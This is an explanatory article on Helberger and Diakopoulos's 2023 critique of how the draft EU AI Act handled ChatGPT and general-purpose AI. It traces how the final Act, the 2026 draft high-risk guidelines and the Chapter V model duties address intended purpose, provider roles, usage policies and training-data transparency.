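# Helberger and Diakopoulos on ChatGPT and the EU AI Act: the 2023 critique and what the law did next

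## The 2023 essay and the draft law it criticised

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It rests on the idea that an AI system's purpose should determine the duties attached to it. For example, a company selling software to score exams has heavy duties, while the maker of a spam filter has none.

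ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, has no purpose in that sense. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) argued that a law designed this way could not classify such a system. Natali Helberger is a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and Nicholas Diakopoulos is a scholar of computational journalism at Northwestern University in the United States. The journal *Internet Policy Review* published their short essay on 16 February 2023, a day after receiving it, while the Act was still being negotiated. They collected no data and took many of their facts from news stories of the preceding weeks. Since then, the EU has written separate rules for general-purpose models and brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online services, so a good part of what they claimed can now be checked against events.

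### How the draft sorted AI systems

The 2021 proposal ranked uses of AI by risk. The Commission wanted to ban the practices in the highest category. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, gives as examples social scoring by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. Systems in the next category, high-risk uses such as exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, had to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The vast majority of AI systems, such as spam filters and video games, carried no duties.

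The draft law had a small set of transparency rules for systems that ranked between high-risk uses and low-risk ones such as spam filters. Lennett (2023), in *Can Europe's Laws Keep Up with AI's New Arms Race?*, describes these rules as covering consumer-facing services, which had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system and label deep fakes. As a chatbot, ChatGPT was subject to at least these rules.

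A system could be high-risk either as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated or because its use appeared in Annex III, a list that included sorting job applications and scoring exams. Helberger and Diakopoulos discuss only the list, the part that matters for a chatbot.

Whether a system's use was on the list depended on its "intended purpose". Helberger and Diakopoulos link to the Council of the EU's version of the draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Its Article 3(12) defined intended purpose as the use "for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's instructions, sales brochures, public statements and technical documentation. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept to EU product safety law, where it makes good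 sense. A company that builds a surgical robot, for example, knows what the robot is for, writes it in the manual and can test for it before the first sale.

By late 2022 the Council had loosened the rule slightly, so that a use listed in Annex III would not count as high-risk if the system's output was "purely accessory" to the decision. The essay does not mention this exception and treats every system for an Annex III area as high-risk.

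The draft also assigned duties by role. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The draft's "user", called the "deployer" in the final Act, was any person or body with authority over the system's use, such as a school that has a chatbot mark essays. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem at home is an end user, and the draft gave end users few rights or duties. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Czech presidency's version of October that year, added an Article 2(8) that exempted people acting in a purely private capacity from every duty except the transparency ones.

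### General-purpose AI in the drafts

The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, addressed the gap in November 2021 under the Slovenian presidency, a year before ChatGPT came out. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) stated that general-purpose systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". A system without an intended purpose fell into no risk tier, so the company that built it had no duties. Anyone who then put the system to a regulated use would legally become its provider and take on all the duties. The problem Helberger and Diakopoulos raised in 2023 was therefore already known, and the first official answer to it had been to exempt the builder.

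The French presidency changed direction the following spring. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* covers a meeting on 17 May 2022 at which member states discussed a new definition of these systems. The Czech presidency then finished the text, dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. Ministers adopted it as their negotiating position on 6 December, according to the Council of the EU's press release of the same day, *Council of EU* (2022). The drafters had in mind image recognition, translation and question answering, which all appear in the definition, but not a consumer product with tens of millions of users.

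The new rules were in three articles. Article 4a took general-purpose systems out of the ordinary high-risk regime and placed them under Article 4b, though the bans and transparency duties still applied. Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Such a system would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act (detailed secondary law), due within eighteen months of the Act's entry into force. Paragraph 6 of the same article dealt with the missing purpose by requiring references to intended purpose in the high-risk rules to be read as references to "possible use" as a high-risk system.

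Under the first paragraph of Article 4c, the requirements for general-purpose systems "shall not apply when the provider has explicitly excluded all high-risk uses". The provider had to state the exclusion "in the instructions of use or information accompanying the general purpose AI system", so on its face, a provider could avoid the requirements with one sentence in a manual.

Helberger and Diakopoulos describe this clause as an opt-out and conclude that the provider's incentives to think about safety from the start are "potentially close to zero". They leave out the two paragraphs that follow it in the Council of the EU's text. The provider had to make the exclusion "in good faith", and the exclusion was not valid if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected misuse, or heard of it from others, also had to take "necessary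 and proportionate measures" to prevent further misuse, taking into account the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks.

The omission matters because ChatGPT would have been a poor candidate for a good-faith exclusion. The essay's opening list of things the chatbot can do includes grading school essays and judging résumés, and OpenAI could hardly have claimed not to know about either. The October draft of the Council of the EU had also added fines for general-purpose providers that broke the rules that applied to them. However, the draft's definitions did not explain what counted as "sufficient reasons", and providers had to act on misuse only once it was detected or reported, which gave them some reason not to look for it. "Close to zero" is too strong for this text, but it seems fair to make the milder complaint that the clause invited providers to exempt themselves in writing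 and left authorities to object afterwards.

The European Parliament, whose agreement the Act also needed, was still working on its own position. On 6 February 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated a new Annex III. Competition Policy International's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments To AI Act* reports that the new annex added AI-written text that a reader could mistake for human work. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* (2023) quotes a version dated 15 February, the day the journal received the essay. The new entry covered complex text, such as news articles and novels, that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". It exempted text that a human reviews and for which someone bears legal or editorial responsibility. Deep fakes had a separate entry. The same version would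 also have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, whether or not anyone had built them into something else.

### The argument of the essay

Helberger and Diakopoulos begin with two features that distinguish generative AI from the systems for which the Commission had written the Act. The first, which they call dynamic context, is that nobody builds these systems for a particular setting or conditions of use. The second is scale. The threshold for becoming a user is very low, because anyone who can write a sentence can operate ChatGPT, and its output is ordinary text, sound or video that needs no expert to interpret it.

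Helberger and Diakopoulos connect the range of uses to the amount of training data, which they put at 300 billion words for ChatGPT, drawn from personal data, policy documents, news, literature and more. They also cite 100 million active users in the first months to show its scale. Both numbers come from an article in *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public, and not from OpenAI, but the argument depends little on their precision.

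Helberger and Diakopoulos argue that the two features create three difficulties for the draft law: sorting such systems into tiers, foreseeing their risks, and the amount of rule-making left to private contracts.

#### Sorting into tiers

The draft based a system's risk tier on the purpose its provider intended. The provider of a general-purpose system has no particular purpose in mind, so the deployer chooses one. If a teacher uses ChatGPT to write a film review and then to mark exam papers, the same software moves from a low tier to the high-risk one, and OpenAI has no part in the decision. End users also create risks, but the law mostly doesn't cover them.

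Helberger and Diakopoulos find two possible readings of the words "may be used" in Article 4b, which determine when the provider's duties begin, and see problems with both. If the duties begin only when someone actually puts the system to a high-risk use, they come too late, because the faults are already in the model. Biased data, privacy violations and unlawfully used material will, they write, "trickle down into a myriad of possible future applications". Neither a teacher nor any of the thousands of other deployers who have built on the same model can clean OpenAI's training data. OpenAI could have done so, but under this reading it had no legal reason to at the time.

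If the mere possibility of a high-risk use is enough, every generative system is high-risk from its first day, since nobody can rule out that someone will grade exams with it. A tool that mostly writes poems and birthday messages would have to meet the standard for exam-scoring software. Helberger and Diakopoulos see "a serious risk of over-regulation" in this, but give it only one sentence. Industry had already pressed the point much harder. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected on 30 November 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from systems that use such AI in high-risk areas. The federation and the two scholars agreed that general-purpose AI did not fit the scheme, but the federation wanted the technology spared from broad regulation, while the scholars wanted the scheme changed.

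The draft was less ambiguous than the essay suggests. The phrase "possible use" in Paragraph 6 of Article 4b points fairly clearly to the second reading, under which the danger would be over-regulation. But the Council also left room between the two extremes, because the implementing act was supposed to adapt the requirements to what general-purpose providers could technically do. In February 2023 nobody could tell whether the result would be much lighter than the rules for exam software, and Helberger and Diakopoulos call it "laudable" that the draft allowed more time to decide.

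#### Risks that nobody can list in advance

Annex III names uses, so it can protect people only if legislators know which uses are dangerous. Helberger and Diakopoulos argue that legislators cannot know this about a versatile system used by 100 million people. People were only beginning to find out what the technology could do in classrooms, at work and at home.

Helberger and Diakopoulos cite Parliament's amendments as an example of a hasty guess. In their view, the negotiators treated inauthenticity as the main danger when they added deceptive text and deep fakes to the list. They name other risks: loss of privacy, harm to creative work, factual errors, answers that nobody can verify, easily produced disinformation, cybersecurity, and reliance on ChatGPT for legal expertise. For the last, they link to a news report about a Colombian judge who had used it for a ruling. They also raise the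 risk of a "melt-down" of the regulators themselves under the number of cases.

Helberger and Diakopoulos call Annex III "difficult-to-change". That is only partly right, since the Council of the EU's text let the Commission add or remove uses by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Their deeper objection still holds, because however quick the procedure is, someone must first recognise and describe a dangerous use, and by then a service of this size may already have done the damage.

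#### Rules by contract

If the law cannot define what a system is for, the provider and its customers will settle it between themselves, largely through instructions and terms of use that set the conditions of lawful use and assign responsibility. Lawyers call such rules private ordering. A deployer with a legal duty to ensure data quality or human oversight needs information that only the provider has, while the provider relies on its users to learn how the system behaves in practice.

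OpenAI had already drawn up its own "greater risk" categories, including healthcare, therapy, wellness, coaching, finance and news, and imposed extra obligations on customers in those fields. Not all of the categories matched the Act's high-risk list. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited much more than Article 5 of the draft would have banned. Its prohibitions included generating false information to harm others, defamation, harassment, giving medical advice and interpreting medical results.

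Helberger and Diakopoulos consider such terms useful but worry about who writes them. The provider knows more than the customer and usually has the stronger bargaining position, and liability law gives it a reason to push responsibility onto the weaker party. They see the exclusion clause in Article 4c as an example of this. A patchwork of company rules could also undo the legal certainty and standardisation the Act was meant to bring. Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023), an early response from an organisation interested in open-source AI, was more hopeful. It suggested considering how regulation could work together with licences that have built-in use restrictions.

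Helberger and Diakopoulos write that the fairness and quality of instructions were not subject to any requirements. This is too broad, because the draft did prescribe some of the content of instructions for high-risk systems, and in October 2022 the Council of the EU had added a description of the system's expected output to the list. Their complaint is easier to defend on whether the terms were fair to the customer.

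### What the authors proposed

Helberger and Diakopoulos mainly propose making general-purpose AI a "general-risk category" in its own right, instead of fitting it into the high-risk tier or leaving it out. They cite chatbots and deep fakes as a precedent, because the draft already gave these their own short set of duties. The duties for general-purpose AI would fit its characteristics and apply even before it had a particular use. The essay does not list these duties in full.

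Helberger and Diakopoulos's most developed example concerns training data. The draft's rules on data quality covered completeness, accuracy and bias, but not whether the provider should have taken the data at all. They call this issue "extraction fairness", meaning the legal and moral concerns about exploiting people's work on a large scale without their knowledge, permission, credit or pay.

For risks that nobody can foresee, Helberger and Diakopoulos look to Article 34 of the DSA. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to check their services regularly for systemic risks, which the DSA treats as harms to fundamental rights and society arising from services of that size. They find it "conceivable" that providers of very large generative models should have a similar duty to monitor and reduce such risks. The law would then not need to name each danger in advance, because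 providers would have to keep looking for them. They do not say how large "very large" is, or whether to measure it by users, computing power or something else.

Their third recommendation is some mechanism for public authorities to check whether contract terms and instructions are fair, adequate and of decent quality. They don't name an authority or a standard of fairness.

Finally, they ask legislators to reconsider the distinctions between provider, professional user and end user, but do not propose new ones. They are most concerned about the end user, a private person who may cause harm with the system or suffer it, who accepts the provider's terms without negotiating them, and whom the draft mentioned mainly to exempt. The Council's text let anyone complain about a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority, the national body that would enforce the Act, but it gave private users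 almost no other role.

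## Who is responsible when a general chatbot ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer receives two hundred applications for one job. A recruiter pastes the CVs and the job advertisement into ChatGPT, asks for a ranking and invites the top ten to interview. Helberger and Diakopoulos mentioned this use, and the final Act still lists recruitment in Annex III. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk use.

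The employer would struggle to argue that a ranking is too minor to count as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts some systems in Annex III areas, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), tools that structure CV data, find duplicates or plan interviews may be exempt, but tools that score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk. The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their work history very probably counts as profiling.

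Having a recruiter read the ranking before deciding doesn't help much. Under paragraph 70 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. It matters only as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory enough for the exemption.

The AI Act places heavy duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the law, lists risk management, logs, data governance, human oversight, instructions for deployers and registration in an EU database. The system has to meet the requirements before it goes on the market or into service. A deployer has far fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions and supervise the system's use. Whether OpenAI or the employer is the provider of the CV-ranking system therefore determines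 who has the heavier duties.

### How an employer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the final Act allocates responsibility when someone other than the original provider changes a system or its use. Under paragraph 1(c), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces with the 2026 amendments, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose AI system, in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants therefore takes on the provider's duties if recruitment was not already part of ChatGPT's intended purpose, even if the employer does not modify the software.

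An employer that buys a specialised CV-ranking product is only a deployer, because the company that built the product is its provider. Oddly, an employer that uses a general chatbot for the same job has to answer for data governance and risk management as if it had developed the system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) names control and foreseeability among the principles for dividing duties between model companies, integrators and deployers. An employer that chooses a chatbot to rank applicants can foresee that use, but it controls only the prompt and the hiring decision.

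It is also unclear how much a deployer must do to change a system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, gives repurposing a system for a high-risk area as an example of a change that can move it into another risk tier. But Article 25 has no threshold that separates one recruiter's experiment from a company-wide procedure with a saved prompt and fixed criteria. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the civil-society group CDT Europe has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities.

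Once the employer is the provider, OpenAI stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", but Article 25(2) requires OpenAI to cooperate closely with the employer. Under the AI Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act, this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. An employer that has never seen ChatGPT's training data could hardly show compliance without such help.

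OpenAI can avoid having to cooperate and provide documentation, however, because the paragraph does not apply if the first provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception would also cancel the rule that releases OpenAI from being the provider. But the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the legislators probably meant to cancel only those duties.

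The exception in Article 25(2) is what remains of Article 4c, the exclusion clause in the Council's 2022 draft. Article 4c would have freed a provider from all the requirements for general-purpose systems, whereas Article 25(2) frees it only from helping a customer who has already taken over the high-risk duties. But Article 25(2) lacks the old clause's safeguards. It does not require good faith, and a provider keeps the exception even if it learns that customers ignore the exclusion. The essay's complaint about incentives therefore still holds, though more narrowly. A provider that writes the exclusion avoids the work of preparing documents and test access, which the Omnibus increased.

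The one other provision the employer could use is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company whose AI system or model goes into it to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The exception for excluded uses in paragraph 2 does not extend to paragraph 4, so in principle the employer could still ask OpenAI for such an agreement. But OpenAI probably has little reason to sign one with a customer that is breaking its terms.

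### Paragraph 12 and the provider's own materials

All this assumes that ChatGPT was not high-risk before the employer used it, because Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines makes that assumption doubtful.

Under paragraph 12, if a provider describes a system with many purposes as "broadly applicable" to all kinds of tasks, without consistent limits or an exclusion of high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include those uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The description is drawn from the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms alone is not enough if the provider's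 examples or product positioning promote them.

The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) still depends on what the provider specifies, but the Commission has added a rule for providers that specify no particular purpose. Under paragraph 12, a system sold without limits is in effect intended for every purpose. The Council had first proposed, in 2021, that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose. DLA Piper calls the Commission's rule a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it "may set a high bar" for providers that want to rebut it.

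The employer's legal position therefore depends on how the provider describes its product. Suppose first that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as an assistant for any kind of work, without mentioning any limits. Ranking CVs is an obvious use of such a product, so the system is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. As the provider, OpenAI must meet the requirements for high-risk systems even if no recruiter has used it yet. The employer remains a deployer because it has not changed the system's purpose, which already included recruitment.

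OpenAI's terms of service might prohibit recruitment decisions while its sales pages present a human resources department as a satisfied customer. This is realistic, since DLA Piper notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly market their products for human resources and recruitment. Under paragraph 12, the prohibition would fail, and the outcome would be the same as if OpenAI had set no limits. OpenAI also could not use the exception in Article 25(2), which applies only when someone else has turned the system into a high-risk one.

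If OpenAI excludes recruitment and every other Annex III use in all its materials, and none of its examples suggests otherwise, ChatGPT is not high-risk. An employer that ranks CVs with it then breaks OpenAI's terms and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would have to document and test a system it cannot inspect, and OpenAI does not have to cooperate. In practice, the employer's only safe course is not to use ChatGPT to rank applicants, so a consistent exclusion has much the same effect as banning employers from this use.

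In the essay's dilemma, duties either come too late or apply to every generative system. Paragraph 12 avoids the delay when a provider sells its chatbot for all uses, because the provider must classify the system before selling it. It also doesn't make every chatbot high-risk, because a provider can avoid that classification by giving up the high-risk uses.

But if a provider excludes all Annex III uses, the high-risk duties again come late. They begin only when an employer ranks its first applicant, and they fall on that employer, which cannot correct the model. The Act's separate duties for model providers fill part of this gap. A provider that wants to keep even one Annex III use has to bring a product used mostly to draft emails up to the standard for recruitment software, unless it offers a separate version for that use. This is close to the over-regulation that the essay warned about,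 although paragraph 12 lets the provider choose whether to face it.

### The dispute over paragraph 12

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) describes an early concern of Microsoft and OpenAI that their systems would become high-risk by default if they allowed customers to use them in high-risk settings. Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026), published when the consultation closed, reports that business groups responded to the draft guidelines by warning that the Commission risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

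BSA, a trade association for business software companies, objected in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (15 July 2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wanted the Commission to give weight to contract terms and usage policies that limit high-risk uses, and to provide examples of sufficient limits. It also argued that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use always changes the system's purpose under Article 25(1)(c), and that the customer alone should then be responsible.

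BSA's September 2026 paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...*, went further. It argued that a general-purpose system can by nature do many things, and that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA concluded that the Commission had turned "the Act's intended-purpose test into a capability test" and asked it to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

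Abel Dantas disagrees. He represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of roughly 180 members that gives the Commission expert advice. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic are also members. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas calls the objection a strawman and says the large model providers have pressed it in the consultation and in public. Under paragraph 12, a chatbot that can rank CVs is high-risk only if its provider also presents it as fit for anything and fails to limit it.

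Dantas is right about the wording. The sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses illustrates the rule before it, which depends on how the provider presents the system. BSA's September paper treats the sentence as a separate rule. Paragraph 12 is about limits in the provider's materials, so it does not require the provider to make every high-risk use technically impossible. Dantas seems to want more than this, as he speaks of a "real exclusion" and of versions that exclude the prohibited uses. The final guidelines could usefully settle whether a provider that describes its limits consistently must also enforce them in the software.

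Dantas's second argument is that providers can block particular uses, because they have already trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for bomb-making or bioweapon instructions. This shows that training can restrict a model, but requests to rank applicants are harder to detect than requests for weapon instructions, which are usually recognisable from their content. A request to compare twenty texts against a list of criteria could concern job applicants, restaurant reviews or holiday flats, and a recruiter can delete the word "applicant". A provider could stop most open attempts to rank CVs, though probably not all, and it would also block some harmless uses.

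BSA has a stronger point about the law. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Commission repeats in paragraph 10 that such misuse lies outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it treats foreseeability as a sign of what the provider intended. The German Chamber of Commerce, DIHK, has also asked for a clearer distinction between the two concepts. A company that has never mentioned recruitment could argue in court that it has not "specified" recruitment as a use, as Article 3(12) requires. The Commission would presumably answer that a company advertising a tool for every task has specified this one too. That seems the more natural reading of a sales page, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can decide the matter.

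BSA's solution would go too far the other way. BSA proposed that a system should not count as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost any chatbot maker could truthfully say this and still sell to recruiters.

Dantas sees three honest options for a provider: comply for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version without the high-risk uses. He adds that if a company thinks a use is harmless, or could even make decisions fairer, it should argue for taking that use off the list. He gives careful AI grading of students as an example of a debate worth having.

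### Guidelines still in draft and rules postponed

The consultation on the draft guidelines ran from 19 May to 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It appears not to have done so by late November. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a customer becomes a provider, and there is no sign that it has adopted those either. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that certain deployers of high-risk systems must carry out.

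The high-risk duties for Annex III uses do not apply yet, because the AI Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of June. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

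The Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so an employer that ranks CVs with ChatGPT today does not break them, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. The start date may also matter for chatbots already on sale. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, Article 111(2) applies the high-risk rules to systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. BSA wants the Commission to move that cut-off to December 2027 as well. The essay's and the industry's fears of over-regulation cannot be tested in practice until the duties apply.

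### Usage policies as evidence

Helberger and Diakopoulos worried that rules would be set by contract rather than by law, which they called private ordering. The Commission's draft guidelines partly allow this, because paragraph 12 counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies as evidence of a system's intended purpose, although Article 3(12) does not mention them. A company's rules for its customers therefore help determine its own legal duties. LexisNexis had predicted in January 2025 that intended purpose would drive acceptable-use policies and contract negotiations.

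OpenAI's early 2023 terms would probably not have kept ChatGPT out of the high-risk tier, because they put extra obligations on customers in "greater risk" fields but did not rule out those uses. Any policy that allows a chatbot to assess job applicants as long as a person reviews the result would have the same problem. Human review does not change what the system is for, so such a policy would confirm that recruitment is an intended use.

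Market surveillance authorities, which supervise the provider's classification, now have a reason to check whether these terms match the marketing. This partly answers Helberger and Diakopoulos's call for public scrutiny. Helberger and Diakopoulos also wanted scrutiny of whether terms are fair, but the Act has no procedure for that. The closest provision is Article 25(4), under which the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers of general-purpose models, may recommend model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These model terms would be free to use but voluntary. EU consumer law restricts unfair terms in contracts with private users, but those rules don't cover employers because they are not consumers.

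Paragraph 12 could even make the terms harsher for customers. A chatbot maker is safest if it prohibits every Annex III use in all its materials, and an authority checking them for consistency would not object. An employer that ranks applicants anyway would then take on the provider's duties without any right to cooperation under Article 25(2). Helberger and Diakopoulos had warned about this shift of responsibility onto the weaker party.

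## The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models

A provider that keeps its chatbot out of the high-risk tier still has duties under the AI Act if it also developed the underlying model. Chapter V of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, sets rules for general-purpose AI models regardless of how they are used. The draft that Helberger and Diakopoulos criticised had no such chapter. Chapter V comes closer than any other part of the Act to the general-risk category they proposed.

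### From foundation models to Chapter V

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call it the first draft to fully account for developments in general-purpose AI. The position defined "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and placed duties on the companies that train them. Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, said the aim was to cover the whole value chain. If developers tested and documented a model early, they could deal with faults such as language bias before anyone built a product on it. Helberger and Diakopoulos had made much the same argument in February.

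That autumn several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, resisted binding rules for foundation models and preferred codes of conduct. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. The final text refers only to general-purpose AI, and Gstrein and colleagues find its requirements somewhat looser than those in Parliament's version. It also dropped the Annex III entry for AI-written text, which the essay had criticised as a hasty guess. Article 50 instead requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format.

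Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, argued that regulation should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. They thought that non-discrimination law might still apply to developers. They also wanted to extend the DSA's core content moderation rules to large generative models, so that people could report illegal output and approved organisations could act as "trusted flaggers".

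A good argument for this view is that a model can't rank an applicant or mark an exam until someone builds it into a system and uses it. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) accept that the Act could have left responsibility with system providers, and explain why legislators did not do so. System providers said they could not answer for risks that came from the model, and model providers said the same about risks that appeared only in someone else's system. Legislators did not want the two groups to blame each other indefinitely, and also believed some risks came from the models themselves. The final Act therefore regulates both uses (Annex III) and models (Chapter V).

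### Two levels of duties

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The models behind ChatGPT fit this definition, while ChatGPT itself is a general-purpose AI system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

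All providers of such models have four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
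- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The two documentation duties do not apply to free and open-source models, unless they belong to the higher tier. Open-source providers still need the copyright policy and the summary.

The higher tier is for models "with systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

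Under Article 51 of the Act, a model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

When designating a model, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Most concern the model itself, including its number of parameters, training data, computing power and benchmark performance. The AI Act Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The last two criteria concern the model's reach. Under the first of these, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.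 The other is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

### A large model with few users and a small one with many

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^25 operations and sells access only to a few hundred engineers. The model used twice the computing power needed for the presumption, so the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties of the higher tier. It may argue that the model is an exception, but only on the basis of the model's specific characteristics. A short customer list would probably not be enough, because it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

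Another company trains a model with 5×10^24 operations and offers it in a free homework app with 100 million registered users. That is fifty times the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, but half the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The provider must write the documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary, but Chapter V does not require it to look for harm to pupils or report serious incidents.

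The Commission could change that by designating the popular model. Under Recital 111, its overall assessment would include the number of business and end users. Having 100 million users would weigh heavily, but no number of users automatically places a model in the higher tier. The provider could object that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mid-sized model may lack. The Commission would point to the words "or an impact" in Article 51. Both readings seem arguable, and it is unclear from the wording how far reach can make up for modest capabilities.

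The ChatGPT that Helberger and Diakopoulos wrote about would probably have started in the lower tier if Chapter V had applied in February 2023, although it was the fastest-growing consumer application of its day. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train the underlying model, but outside estimates put it at a few times 10^24 operations.

Chapter V has the main feature of a general-risk category. General-purpose AI has its own duties, which begin when a company puts a model on the market, regardless of how the model is used. But these duties apply to the model rather than the chatbot, so design choices in the product, such as how confidently it words an answer or whether it remembers earlier conversations, matter only indirectly. Helberger and Diakopoulos also stressed the scale of use, whereas the main trigger in Chapter V is the scale of training. The two often go together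 for the largest companies, whose current models exceed the threshold, but a popular model can fall below it.

### Extraction fairness: knowledge, permission, credit and pay

Two of the duties in Article 53 bear on extraction fairness, the essay's concern about how companies take people's work for training.

The training summary helps people most in finding out what a model was trained on, though only after the training. It must be public and "sufficiently detailed", and it must follow a template from the AI Office. Companies have to list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content, but not individual works. A newspaper can therefore often find out whether a company copied its website, but a novelist usually can't tell whether a particular book was in the data.

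A provider's copyright policy must "identify and comply with" reservations of rights under Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has objected. A provider must respect an objection but does not have to ask first. Helberger and Diakopoulos complained of use without authorisation, which the Act allows if the rightholder has not objected. Objecting also does not remove a work from a model already trained. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, adds a few commitments, such as not bypassing paywalls when collecting data and giving rightholders a contact for complaints.

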